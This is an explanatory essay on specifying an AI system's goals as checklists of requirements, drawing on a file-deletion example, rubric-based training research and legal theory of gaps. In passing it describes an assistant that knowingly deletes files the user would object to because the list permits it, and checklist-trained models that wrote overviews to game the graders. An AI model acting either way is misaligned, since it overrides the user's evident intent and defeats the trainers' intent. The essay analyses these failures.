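# Specifying an AI system's objectives as a checklist of requirements, and what happens when the list is incomplete

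## Requirements, checklists and user intent

One way to tell an AI system what a person wants is to give it a checklist of requirements, all of which a result must meet to be acceptable. Users include checklists in their requests, and developers use them to train models and to guide how the models behave in general. No checklist covers everything its author cares about. The system has to decide the rest by using a default or by inferring it from what it knows about people and tasks, and it can decide badly while still meeting every requirement.

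A requirement is a condition on an action or an answer, stated so that someone can judge whether it is met. "Delete nothing outside the documents folder" is a requirement, but "Be careful with my files" is not, because two people could watch the same deletion and disagree about whether it was careful. Requirements also differ from preferences. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a method for training language models against checklists, uses a prompt that tells a model to write yes/no questions for grading a response. The prompt excludes any question that is not essential to a completely correct response, even if a "yes" would indicate a better response.

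*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) defines a checklist as a series of yes/no requirements such that a response is acceptable if and only if the answer to every one of them is yes. Every item must therefore be necessary, so that one failure is enough to reject a response whatever its other merits. The items together must also be sufficient, so that nothing off the list could make a response unacceptable. Whoever writes a checklist can usually ensure that every item is necessary by leaving out doubtful ones, but making the list sufficient is much harder. Viswanathan and colleagues ask only that a checklist cover "most relevant aspects of quality".

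### The file-deletion example

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents handle what users leave unsaid, gives the example request "Delete old documents to free up space". (An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by moving or deleting files.) The request implicitly excludes active projects and files without backups. Suppose a more careful user adds three conditions: every deleted file must be more than two years old, it must be in the documents folder, and the deletions together must free at least 20 GB. The user does not say to keep files that have no other copy or files that other people use, perhaps because both requirements seemed too obvious to mention.

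In this example, an action is a choice of which files to delete. The permitted set contains every action that meets all the requirements on the list. The intended set contains every action that the user would accept if they understood it and its effects. Suppose the folder holds 40 GB of files more than two years old. Of these, 10 GB exist nowhere else, another 5 GB are files that colleagues still open, and the remaining 25 GB are neither. Deleting just those 25 GB is in both sets, while deleting all 40 GB is in the permitted set only.

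A result can also fail the checklist but be acceptable to the user, who would probably not mind if the assistant freed 19.8 GB. This error is less serious than deleting the only copy of a file, because the assistant can make another pass over the folder but nobody can restore the file.

The words "if they understood it and its effects" account for users who are misinformed. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes several things with which an AI system might be aligned, including a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, and the preferences they would have if they were "rational and informed". *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) restates the list and notes that intentions can rest on bad information. A user who wrongly believes that every file has a backup may sincerely intend to delete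 all 40 GB. Past behaviour is little help in this case because, as Gabriel observes, it is reliable evidence only about choices that people encounter in real life, and this user may never have had to choose whether to destroy an only copy.

The intended set is therefore close to Gabriel's informed preferences, but somewhat weaker. Its definition assumes that the user knows the facts, but not that they are fully rational, and the set includes whatever the user would accept, not only what they would like best. It is also not a moral standard, because a well-informed user can accept an action that harms someone else. Gabriel argues that AI systems should align with values, meaning moral beliefs and principles, rather than with what one person wants.

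To get from three conditions to the right 25 GB, an assistant can look for backups and check who has opened a file recently. Inspection alone does not show that a missing backup matters, so the assistant also needs general inference, which means using broad knowledge of people, language and similar tasks to fill in what the list leaves open. People rarely want to lose the only copy of something they wrote, or to break a colleague's work to save disk space. The AI developer Anthropic relies on the same kind of knowledge when it asks its model Claude to respect "background desiderata", standards that a user holds but might not mention even if asked to explain their goals. *Claude's Constitution* gives the example of a programmer who wants help with some code and presumably does not want it back in a different programming language.

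### Intent alignment

Writers on AI use "alignment" in several senses, and Paul Christiano's bears most directly on checklists. Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls it intent alignment, and in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) he described it as the property that a system is "trying to do what we want it to do". This definition doesn't cover how much the system knows or how good it is at the task. In Christiano's example, a system goes to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when in fact the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the system as aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. Knowing the operator better would make it a better assistant, but not more aligned in this sense.

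Two assistants could each delete all 40 GB for different reasons. The first mistakenly believes that the three conditions cover everything the user wants. The second has evidence that the user would object, but deletes the files anyway because the list permits it. Only the first is intent aligned, because it made an honest mistake. A longer list or better general inference would have prevented that mistake. The second already had the information it needed, so a longer list would help only by ruling out that particular action.

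OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, discusses an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. OpenAI treats this as a misunderstood task and classifies it under misaligned goals. By Christiano's definition, however, the assistant might have been aligned and only mistaken about what the user wanted.

A system with no alignment at all can also satisfy a checklist. A short script that sorts files by age and deletes the oldest until it has freed 20 GB can meet all three of the user's conditions without trying to do what anybody wants. The checklist is a test of the action, whereas intent alignment is a property of the system that acts. Christiano admits that his definition is imprecise. It is unclear how words such as "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI system, and he considers "what the operator wants" even harder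 to pin down. A checklist helps with the second difficulty by putting part of what the operator wants into a form that anyone can inspect.

### Scores, examples and principles

Developers also convey what they want in other ways, mostly during training. In the first stage, pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this gives the model broad information and a sense of context. Developers then refine the model, partly by training it on example answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program grades the model's answers and training makes highly graded answers more likely. General inference relies heavily on pre-training, and developers usually use checklists to grade answers in the second stage.

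The most common alternative to a checklist is a single numerical reward. Developers often obtain it from a reward model, a separate model that learns from human judgements to give each answer one number. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, object that nobody can easily tell from such a number why a response scored high or low. If the deletion of all 40 GB scored 0.6, nobody could tell from the number whether the lost copies or the broken shared files had lowered the score, whereas a checklist would show which item failed. But a reward learned from human judgements can reflect concerns that no list contains, because a judge who dislikes the loss of an only copy will give the action a lower score whether or not anyone has written a rule about it.

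Example behaviours have a similar strength. A developer who trains a model to imitate good answers passes on many standards without stating any of them. But examples, unlike requirements, do not identify which of their features mattered. If ten past clean-ups never deleted the only copy of a file, that may reflect a rule against doing so, or the folders may not have contained any such files.

A broad principle such as "be helpful" applies to every case, unlike any checklist, but it settles few of them. For example, deleting a folder might free 40 GB on a user's full disk but also destroy the only copy of a contract. The principle provides no way to weigh the help against the harm, so whoever applies it has to make that judgement.

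Viswanathan and colleagues compared all these forms of guidance on one small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their checklists were specific to each instruction. The table shows the average score on IFEval, which tests mostly formatting constraints, and the overall score on InFoBench, which measures the share of an instruction's requirements that a response meets.

| Guidance in training | IFEval | InFoBench |
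|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Imitation of a larger model's answers | 69.8 | 73.5 |
| Reward model (Skywork) | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| Four fixed qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| Checklist for each instruction | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Only the checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks in the study, but the margins were modest. On AlpacaEval, a test of general conversational help, the Skywork reward model did much better than the checklists. IFEval and InFoBench test requirements that the instruction states. The results therefore support using checklists to make a model attend to a user's stated requirements, but leave open how well checklists handle unstated ones.

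### Where people use checklists

The simplest use of a checklist is in an instruction for one task, like the three conditions on the deletion. The user writes the list, and the user or the assistant can check the outcome against it.

Developers also use checklists as a training signal. The usual name there is rubric, meaning a checklist, often with weights, for grading answers. A verifier, which is either a program or another language model, judges each item. *RubricArmor* (2026) sets out the plainest version. For a query x, a response y and requirements c₁ to cₘ, the verifier returns v(x, y, cᵢ) = 1 if the response meets requirement cᵢ and 0 if it does not. The reward is

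s(x, y) = [v(x, y, c₁) + … + v(x, y, cₘ)] / m,

which is the fraction of requirements met. Shan and Shao give a more general form, in which each item has its own weight and its score need not be 0 or 1.

When scores are averaged, an assistant can violate a requirement and still score well. Suppose a rubric for the deletion task contains all five conditions, the three that the user stated and the two that they did not. An assistant that deletes the only copy of something but meets the other four conditions scores 0.8 under equal weights. If the violated condition has a weight of 20 and the others 100 each, the assistant scores 400/420, or about 0.95. The action is unacceptable under the strict definition, but in training it counts as fairly good and loses only to actions that score higher.

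Viswanathan and colleagues had a language model write checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations, with an importance weight from 0 to 100 for each item. A judge model then scored each response on each item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a given keyword, they included its result in the average. They used the weighted total to decide which of two responses the model being trained should learn to prefer.

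No user wrote any of these lists, so their coverage depended on the model that generated them. The researchers tried asking for a checklist directly, and also tried producing responses of varying quality first and then listing the ways they could fail. In a manual evaluation of 50 instructions, the failure-based method scored 82 out of 100 for comprehensiveness and the direct method scored 74. When a model did the evaluation, over 500 instructions, the failure-based method scored 65 and the direct method 69. Judges evidently disagree about what a complete list should contain.

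A developer can also put requirements in a document that covers all of a model's conduct, often called a constitution or model specification. Shan and Shao treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object at different levels of generality. A constitution supplies criteria before anyone knows what the model will be asked, while a rubric supplies them for one particular input. These documents are only partly checklists. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules and reserves absolute prohibitions for a few cases, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions guidance for instructions that leave an agent to fill in details. A user who forgets to mention shared files may therefore be relying on guidance that the developer wrote well before the request and without knowing about those files.

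## How a list of required conditions can align a system with intent

A checklist brings a system closer to what its user wants by ruling out actions. It works to the extent that it excludes actions the user would reject and allows those the user would accept.

### Necessary and sufficient requirements

If every requirement on a list is necessary, every intended action meets all of them, so the list permits every intended action. If the requirements are also jointly sufficient, the list permits only intended actions. A system could then pick any permitted action and satisfy the user, even if it knew nothing about the user beyond the list.

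Necessary items help even when the list is not sufficient. Adding one can only shrink P and cannot remove any member of I, so the list permits the same acceptable actions and no more unwanted ones than before. The author can add necessary items in any order, without knowing how many are still missing.

Suppose we return to the file-deletion example, but count files instead of gigabytes and treat each file's deletion as a separate action. The folder holds 1,000 files, 300 of which the user would accept losing.

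| Requirements on the list | Deletions permitted | Of these, acceptable | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Over two years old | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Over two years old, backed up | 350 | 300 | 50 |
| Over two years old, backed up, not shared | 310 | 300 | 10 |

The number of acceptable deletions stays at 300 throughout because all three items are necessary. The last ten files are old, backed up and private, but they might be templates that the user still copies every month. Checking the files against the list more carefully would not reveal this, because they meet every item.

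Because a clean-up deletes many files at once, ten wrong files in 310 can be enough to make a mistake likely. An assistant that picked 100 of the 310 at random would delete at least one of the ten about 98% of the time. A list that is nearly sufficient for single files can therefore be far from sufficient for the whole clean-up.

Judging each file separately can also miss problems that arise from deleting several files together. If two identical files count as each other's backup, deleting either one is harmless, but deleting both destroys the contents. The backup requirement has to apply to the whole clean-up, so that a copy of every deleted file still exists at the end.

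Suppose the user then adds that each deleted file must be over 100 MB, because large files free the most space. Of the 310 remaining files, 62 are that large, and 60 of those are acceptable to delete. The new item cuts the wrong deletions from ten to two, but it also blocks 240 deletions that the user would have accepted, and the assistant may no longer be able to free enough space. A cautious user might still choose this, since some deletions are irreversible, but a necessary item would not have required this trade-off.

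Small errors of this kind add up. If each of ten items wrongly excludes 5% of acceptable actions, independently of the others, only about 60% of acceptable actions satisfy the whole list (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A verifier that wrongly fails 5% of acceptable actions on each item has the same effect, even if every item is necessary as written.

No fixed list can be sufficient for everything that people might want, even if it is sufficient for one person's clean-up. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) cite a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria completely fails to capture some possible true reward function. They use the result to argue against single-number rewards, but it applies equally to fixed checklists. If two actions get the same answer on every item, the list cannot distinguish them, and some user may care about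 the difference.

### Checking and correcting items separately

An incomplete list is easier to repair than an incomplete score. If the assistant deletes one of the monthly templates, the user can add a requirement that nobody has opened the file in the past 90 days, without changing the other items. If the rule about shared files is too strict because the colleague has left the company, the user can relax that rule alone. To make the same corrections to a learned score, a developer would have to collect new judgements and retrain the reward model, which could also change scores that were already right.

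Separate questions can make judging more accurate too. Viswanathan and colleagues give the example of a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. A judge model asked for one overall score gave 100 to both a good translation and a garbled string in several languages. When the same model was asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate and complete translation, it gave an average of about 95 to the good answer and 0 to the garbled one. However, a program written to check the same list gave both answers full marks, so the accuracy of an itemised test still depends on the verifier.

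*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rubrics help judge models favor medical answers that practitioners had approved. The researchers paired each approved answer with one they had deliberately altered. Judges of every size scored the approved answer higher more often when they had a rubric written for that question. The smallest judges improved the most, which suggests that a rubric supplies some of the knowledge a weaker judge lacks.

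### Conditions on the action, the result and the procedure

A requirement can restrict what a system does ("delete nothing outside the documents folder"), the state it leaves behind ("at least 20 GB must be free afterwards") or how it carries out the task ("look up a file's backup status before deleting it").

Programmers have written specifications like this for decades. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if condition P is true before program Q starts, condition R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and R is now usually called the postcondition. For the clean-up, a precondition might be that the backup records are up to date, and a postcondition that every deleted file still exists in the backup.

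Distinguishing preconditions from postconditions helps to locate a fault. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) treats a broken precondition as a bug in whatever called the program, and a broken postcondition as a bug in the program itself. If an assistant checks every file against outdated backup records and deletes the only copy of one, then by Meyer's rule the fault lies with whoever was supposed to keep the records current. If the records are correct and the assistant still deletes a file with no backup, the fault is the assistant's.

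Each of Meyer's conditions is a checklist of clauses joined by "and", written so that a programmer can identify each clause separately. A missing postcondition is equivalent to "True", which every outcome satisfies, just as an empty checklist permits every action.

Hoare also gives an early example of an incomplete list. His program divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and he proves that when it finishes, the quotient q and remainder r satisfy x = r + y × q, with r smaller than y. He calls this a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness. The proof covers only runs that finish, and if y is 0 the subtraction never ends. The two conditions also don't state that x and y must keep their original values, which any reader would assume. A program that set x, q and r to 0 and y to 1 would satisfy both conditions without dividing anything.

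Conditions on an AI agent's procedure matter because the agent can reach a good result by luck and might not repeat it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter grade agents on actions they must take, actions they must avoid and the final state of the simulated device. One of their sample criteria requires the agent to check the backup status before deleting anything. An agent that deleted files without checking, and happened to choose only ones with backups, would pass a test of the result but fail this criterion.

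But it is easy to write a procedural condition that is not necessary. If the user had attached a current backup report, an agent could read that instead of querying the backup service, and a rule requiring the query would wrongly fail it. A procedural condition is also not enough by itself, since an agent can look up the backup status and then ignore it. Verifying the procedure also takes more information. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter give their judge model the agent's full sequence of actions as well as the final state.

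Chen and colleagues find the same division in training, where some rubrics grade the final answer and others grade the intermediate steps. Developers grade the steps mainly to catch correct answers that a model reached through faulty reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback

Viswanathan and colleagues try to apply the logic of necessary and sufficient requirements directly to training, in a method they call reinforcement learning from checklist feedback. Their definition accepts a response if and only if every answer is yes, which makes each item necessary and the whole list sufficient. It also requires each answer to depend on the particular response being judged.

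The checklist items were meant to follow naturally from the instruction. Each was also meant to be objective and to test one thing, because earlier work had found that mistakenly rewarding a bad response often does more harm in training than failing to reward a good one.

A model asked directly for a checklist may merely restate the instruction. In the manual evaluation, the failure-based lists were better overall in 56% of cases and the direct ones in 38%. The model trained with failure-based lists also did better on FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints. It met every constraint in 75.3% of cases, compared with 72.8% for the model trained with direct lists. On InFoBench, the two methods were about equal.

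With the lists in hand, training went as follows:

1. The model being trained wrote two responses to each instruction.
2. The judge model and checking programs gave each response a weighted score.
3. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one item.
4. They marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred and used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

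This procedure uses the checklist to rank responses rather than to decide whether each one is acceptable. Even when both responses in a pair fail the checklist, the model learns to favour the one with the higher average score.

The method was slow because grading took about 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, while training took about three. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the grading time by more than half and kept much of the benefit, although the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

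On IFEval and InFoBench, the checklists did better than both reward models in the study, Skywork and ArmoRM. Results on the other three benchmarks were more mixed. The FollowBench column below shows how often a response met every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more ordinary requests, and their columns show how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

| Guidance in training | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
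|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Reward model (Skywork) | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklist for each instruction | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklists did best on instructions with explicit constraints. Skywork was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard and well ahead on AlpacaEval. Answer length seems to explain part of the AlpacaEval lead, because correcting for length roughly halves the lead, to 41.5 for Skywork against 37.1 for the checklists. The rest may reflect qualities that people like in an answer but that no checklist item covered.

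On FollowBench, the checklists helped most with constraints on content, such as a request to account for inflation when answering a question about interest rates. The share of these cases in which the model met every constraint rose from 60.0% to 66.4% with checklists but fell to 52.8% with Skywork.

The reward models were better at picking the answers that people preferred. On RewardBench, which tests this, Skywork beat the checklists in every category for which the paper gives both scores, with the widest gap on safety (93.0 to 71.4). One likely reason is that a checklist derived from a harmful request mostly describes how to fulfil it. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is not meant to replace safety training.

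### The universal requirement

In early experiments, models trained on the checklists sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. For example, a model asked for a short story might describe the characters, the theme and the ending. That description could earn a "yes" on many checklist items even though it wasn't a story.

The researchers responded by adding one "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. To meet it, a response must directly address the request without excessive or off-topic information, and suit the context in tone and formality. Others had already solved a similar problem in reward models that take written instructions by using three standing instructions.

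The overviews scored well enough on the items for training to encourage them, yet they were not acceptable answers. The items may all have been necessary, but they were not sufficient, so the original lists did not meet the "if" half of the definition's "if and only if". The researchers learned this from what the trained models wrote, after they had evaluated the lists and found them fairly comprehensive.

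The repair also departs from their own standards for a good item, because it combines two questions and people can disagree about what counts as "excessive". Its breadth makes it useful, because a judge model can apply it to failures that nobody listed, but the judge must then use general inference to decide what the user wanted. The prompt for scoring individual items repeats the same standards, so a response can lose marks on an item for a fault that the item does not mention.

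### Rubrics in training since 2025

Later work has tested whether training should reward partial success. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that when points are added up, answers that meet different criteria can earn the same reward. With equal weights, an assistant that deletes a shared file scores the same as one that deletes the only copy of a file. Their method instead uses a statistical model from educational testing to estimate an answer's quality from the whole pattern of results. It scored 1.7 points higher than a standard training method across four sets of medical, scientific and general tasks.

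A system can also score well on average and still fail often. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training on instructions with about seven criteria each. On 81 held-out instructions, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Under a strict checklist, the other 51 answers still failed.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, compared three rubric-based rewards for training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, testing the model on instructions whose rubrics human experts had written. It scored 58.1 when training rewarded only answers that met every criterion, 53.6 when training rewarded the fraction of criteria met, and 55.7 with a mixture of the two. The test counted only answers that met every criterion, which favoured the all-or-nothing reward, but a list of true requirements implies the same standard.

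The all-or-nothing reward suits models that already succeed fairly often. If a model meets each of seven criteria 60% of the time, independently, it meets all seven in about 3% of its answers. Many training methods generate a group of answers and compare their rewards. In a group of 16, there is a 63% chance that no answer passes. Every answer then scores zero, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Partial credit would still separate better attempts from worse ones.

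Gunjal and colleagues had models write a rubric for each medical or scientific question, with 7 to 20 items labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. These rubrics are not strictly checklists of requirements, since an answer could miss an optional item and still be acceptable. A fixed list of general items, such as "response is concise", worked less well in training because it missed what particular questions required.

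The researchers also varied what the model writing the rubrics had to go on, and measured the trained models on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
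| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well as an overall rating made with one. Much of the benefit of a good rubric therefore seems to come from the expert knowledge behind it, with a further gain from breaking that knowledge into items. In all three rubric rows, the judge saw the whole rubric but gave one overall rating. This did better overall than adding up fixed weights, but it makes the reward harder to trace to particular items.

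By August 2026, when Shan and Shao surveyed the field, rubric-based training had become a family of methods. In some newer ones, the rubric changes during training as the model improves. EvoLM, for example, began with vague items such as "Ensure mathematical accuracy" and moved to specific ones, such as a check that the answer to a particular problem is 144. The specific item is much easier to verify, but it is useful for only one question.

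Developers have also extended rubrics to models that handle images and sound, and to agents that work through long tasks, where separate criteria for each stage help show which step went wrong. The developers of Step-Audio-R1.5, a spoken-dialogue model, use rubrics to check such things as whether the model remembers earlier instructions. For tone and naturalness, they use comparisons between whole answers instead, so they don't have to write requirements for qualities that are hard to put into words.

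Technical reports suggest that rubric-like criteria now also shape widely used models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek's report describes rubric-guided training for tasks whose results are hard to verify. The GLM-5 report's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity and consistency over long conversations. Shan and Shao caution that developers often document these practices only partly, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the lists are.

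## What a gap is, and what silence can be taken to mean

To judge how complete a checklist is, one must first find what it leaves open. This is hard because nothing in the text marks a missing item. Legal philosophers have argued about this problem for more than a century because courts regularly face disputes that no rule covers. Their most exact account is in *Normative Systems* (1971), by the Argentines Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin.

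### A test for gaps

Alchourrón and Bulygin start from a question about one action. Their main example, retold in English in *Legal Indeterminacy* (Navarro and Rodríguez, 2014), comes from Argentine property law. Someone transfers a house that belongs to another person, and the owner wants it back from the new holder. *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa* (Rodríguez, 1999) lists the three properties that the Civil Code used to decide whether the new holder had to return the house: whether the person who transferred it acted in good faith, whether the new holder did, and whether the new holder paid. The code had rules for several combinations of these properties, but none for the case in which both people acted in good faith and the new holder paid.

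A gap in a set of rules is a combination of relevant properties for which the rules give no answer. You can find the gaps in any set of rules by listing the properties the rules depend on, forming every combination of having and lacking them, and checking whether the rules give an answer for each.

Suppose a user gives an assistant two rules for the files in a folder. The assistant may delete files that are over two years old and backed up, and it must keep files that colleagues still use. These rules mention three yes-or-no properties, which combine to give eight cases.

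| Over two years old? | Backed up? | Used by colleagues? | Answer under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Conflict: may delete, must keep |
| Yes | Yes | No | May delete |
| Yes | No | Yes | Must keep |
| Yes | No | No | Unsettled |
| No | Yes | Yes | Must keep |
| No | Yes | No | Unsettled |
| No | No | Yes | Must keep |
| No | No | No | Unsettled |

The rules settle four cases, conflict in one and leave three open. The user didn't write that the assistant may delete *only* old, backed-up files, but many readers would sensibly assume it, and that would close all three gaps. Chiassoni's *Legal Gaps* (2021) gives the example of a statute that grants mothers paid parental leave and does not mention fathers. A court can extend the right to fathers by analogy, or it can take the omission as deliberate and refuse them. Both readings fill the gap, with opposite results, and the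 statute's wording supports neither over the other.

The items on a strict checklist only rule actions out. The list can still seem to have no gaps, because every action either meets all the items or fails at least one. Suppose a user accepts the deletion of a file if and only if the file is old, backed up and private (meaning that no colleague uses it). Of the eight possible combinations of these properties, the items rule out the seven in which at least one is missing. The "if" half of "if and only if" makes the eighth acceptable, because it permits anything the list does not rule out. A rule like this, which tells the system how to treat whatever a list does not mention, is called a closure rule.

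The number of cases doubles with each yes-or-no property, so ten properties make 1,024 cases and twenty make more than a million. The list doesn't need a separate rule for each case, since "keep files that colleagues still use" settles half of them. But finding the cases that no rule covers becomes much harder as properties are added.

*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in the standards for 5G mobile networks. These standards formally define which messages equipment may receive, but describe in prose how it should respond. The right response depends on the message's many fields and on what the equipment is already doing, so the prose cannot cover every combination. The paper counts a situation as a gap if it can arise and the standard gives no response for it. The researchers used a language model to search 36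 procedures for gaps and for passages with several incompatible readings, and experts accepted 185 of its 197 findings. In 60 cases, two independent implementations behaved differently. When a legal command named an out-of-date session, for example, one implementation closed a single session and the other dropped the device's whole connection.

Dang and colleagues set aside any finding where every reading leads to the same outcome. Gaps in the deletion rules can be harmless too, for instance if the folder contains no files whose treatment the rules leave unsettled.

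### Requirements nobody thought of

A table built from the rules contains only the properties that the rules mention. In the earlier clean-up example, ten of the old, backed-up, private files were templates that the user copied every month. The table has no column for monthly use, so it groups the templates with the rest of those files and gives the answer "may delete". The test finds no gap, even though the user would object to the deletion.

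Alchourrón and Bulygin use the term "axiological gap" for a case that the rules settle, but settle badly, because their author overlooked a property that ought to matter. Rodríguez cites a law in Bologna that punished with the greatest severity anyone who drew blood in the streets. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf held that it did not apply to a surgeon who opened the veins of someone who had collapsed there. The wording covered the surgeon, but presumably only because its drafters had not thought about medical treatment.

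Adding properties to the table splits the existing cases. With ten columns instead of three, the single case of old, backed-up, private files becomes 128 narrower cases. The user's first rule still allows deletion in all 128, including those where the file is a monthly template or a court has ordered the user to preserve it.

Repairing such a rule takes two steps, which Chiassoni illustrates with a law that punishes all assisted suicide. A court might first narrow the law to non-therapeutic cases, which leaves therapeutic ones without a rule, and then supply a rule for those. In the clean-up, the user would first limit the permission to files that are not templates and then tell the assistant to keep the templates.

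Sometimes a rule's author intended a result that others dislike. If the user knew about the templates and wanted to delete them anyway, the rule has no gap of either kind, and anyone who disagrees is disputing the user's values. It is hard to prove what an author would have decided about something they never considered. Rodríguez warns that jurists sometimes present their own value judgements as the legislator's intention, and an assistant could likewise present its own as the user's intention.

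### Vague items and conflicting items

A checklist item can mention the right property and still leave cases open because its words are vague. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but may or may not cover roller skates. Hart thought that general words always have some doubtful cases as well as clear ones, and that legislators cannot remove all the doubt because they cannot foresee every case.

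"Backed up" also has doubtful cases, though it sounds precise. A copy on an external disk clearly counts. A synchronised cloud folder also holds a copy, but the service may delete it as soon as the user deletes the original. The assistant can know exactly how the service works and still not know whether the user would call the folder a backup.

Alchourrón and Bulygin call this a gap of recognition and distinguish it from a gap of knowledge, where the facts are missing. If the assistant cannot open the backup log, access to the log would solve the problem. A vague word, however, needs a decision about its meaning. Chiassoni points out that an author could make that decision in advance with a general rule to read vague words broadly or narrowly. In the clean-up, neither rule is cautious for every item, because reading "backed up" narrowly protects more files, while reading "used by colleagues"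 narrowly exposes more to deletion.

The table also contains a conflict, because the user's rules both allow the assistant to delete old, backed-up files that colleagues use and require it to keep them. Most people would follow the instruction to keep them, but the user never gave either rule priority. Ratti and Rodríguez explain in *On Coherence as a Formal Property of Normative Systems* that conditional rules can be inconsistent for one set of facts and consistent for another. The assistant can therefore go on deleting old, backed-up files that no colleague uses, whatever the user decides about the others.

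When requirements on a strict checklist conflict, no action satisfies all of them. Suppose a user wants 20 GB of free space and no shared files deleted, but the folder has only 15 GB of old, private files. The assistant will discover the conflict when it looks for a clean-up that meets both conditions. It gets no such warning when a requirement has been left off the list.

### Unstated assumptions about the world

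A list can be free of all these faults and still fail because the world is not as its author assumed. Requirements engineers, whose job is to work out what software has to achieve, express this dependence with a formula by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, writes it as

D, S ⊢ R.

D stands for the domain assumptions, which are assumptions about the system's surroundings. S stands for the specification, which describes how the system behaves. R stands for the requirements, which here means the effects that people want in the world. The items on a checklist belong to S. The symbol ⊢ means that D and S together must entail R.

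For the clean-up, R might be that no document is lost for good, and S that the assistant deletes a file only if the backup log lists it. S does not guarantee R without a further assumption, D, that every file in the log has a readable copy on the backup drive. If the drive works, the assistant can delete 300 logged files and lose nothing, but if the drive has failed and the log still lists those files, following S just as carefully destroys the last readable copy of each.

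Berry gives an example of a program that is good enough in one setting but not in another, even though its scores are the same in both. The program searches 1,000 images, 200 of which show a stop sign. It returns 400 images, of which 190 show one, so it finds 95% of the signs, but more than half of its output is wrong. The program is useful if people check its output before using it as training data, because they have to look at only 400 images instead of 1,000. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to check, and the false alarms would cause needless stops and possibly rear-end collisions.

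Because D is a claim about the world, better wording cannot make it true. The author can turn an assumption into an item, for example by requiring the assistant to restore one file from the backup drive before it deletes anything. That would catch a dead drive, but it would rely on the new assumption that a drive that can return one file can return the rest.

### Whether a finite list can be complete

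John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, described this difficulty in *Circumscription* (1980) and called it the qualification problem. He wanted programs to reason from common-sense knowledge written as sentences of logic, but found that even simple rules needed an implausible number of conditions. For example, to cross a river in a rowing boat, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements not yet stated".

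The argument that no finite list is complete has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If two actions get the same answer on every item, the list gives them the same verdict.
2. A finite list mentions only some properties of an action and its circumstances. In an open-ended task, other properties can vary while the listed ones stay the same.
3. Whatever the list, at least one property it leaves out would matter to the user in some possible circumstances.
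4. So for any finite list, there are two possible actions that get the same verdict although the user would accept only one of them. The list is wrong about the other.

The first premise follows from what a checklist is. The other two rest on experience, since McCarthy observes that people can always think of another condition but does not prove it. The argument shows only that failures are possible, not that they are frequent. For example, one of McCarthy's further conditions is that no sea monster swallows the boat, and most people can safely omit it.

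Chen and colleagues cite a proof about fixed criteria that reaches a similar conclusion by considering every preference someone might have. The qualification problem arises even for a single user with settled preferences, because circumstances can change.

### Narrow domains and catch-all items

In some narrow domains, the second premise is false. *The Specification Spectrum* (2026), an essay on AI-written software, describes a test for programs that sort numbers. The test generates many inputs and checks that each number in the output is no larger than the next. A program that always returned an empty list would pass. Adding the condition that the output must contain exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as before, closes the gap. Together, the two conditions allow only one output for each input, so they are complete for sorting whole numbers.

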